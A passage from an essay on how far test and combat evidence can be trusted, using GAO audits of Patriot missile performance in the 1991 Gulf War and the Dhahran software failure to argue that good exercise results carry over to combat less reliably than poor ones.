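Good conditions for gathering evidence help only if someone collects the data. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries defended fixed sites in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army later lowered its claimed success rates to 70% of the Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel (TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*). GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that nobody could know the true figure, because the Army hadn't collected performance data. Only about 9% of launches had produced strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it.

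In an earlier review of the Army's 70% claim, GAO found that one of the main supporting documents covered only a third of the Saudi engagements. The document also counted a Scud as destroyed unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. A force makes the same assumption when it treats every attack as lawful until someone finds a dead civilian.

Results from tests and quiet periods are reliable evidence only for similar conditions. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* traces the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown some loss of accuracy after only eight hours, but the Army had never expected the system to run continuously for so long. A test lasting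 an afternoon could have accurately recorded that the system worked and still missed the error.

Poor results carry over from exercises to combat better than good ones. Operators who approve planted errors in a calm simulator will probably approve similar ones when tired and under attack, although real stakes may make some more careful. Operators who catch 90% of planted errors have shown that they can do so with those targets, that software and that amount of time. The Gettysburg's crew had trained too, but not enough with the aircraft they had to recognise. An auditor could reasonably use the 90% as an optimistic assumption about combat, and should lower it whenever the enemy, the software or the pace differs from the exercise.
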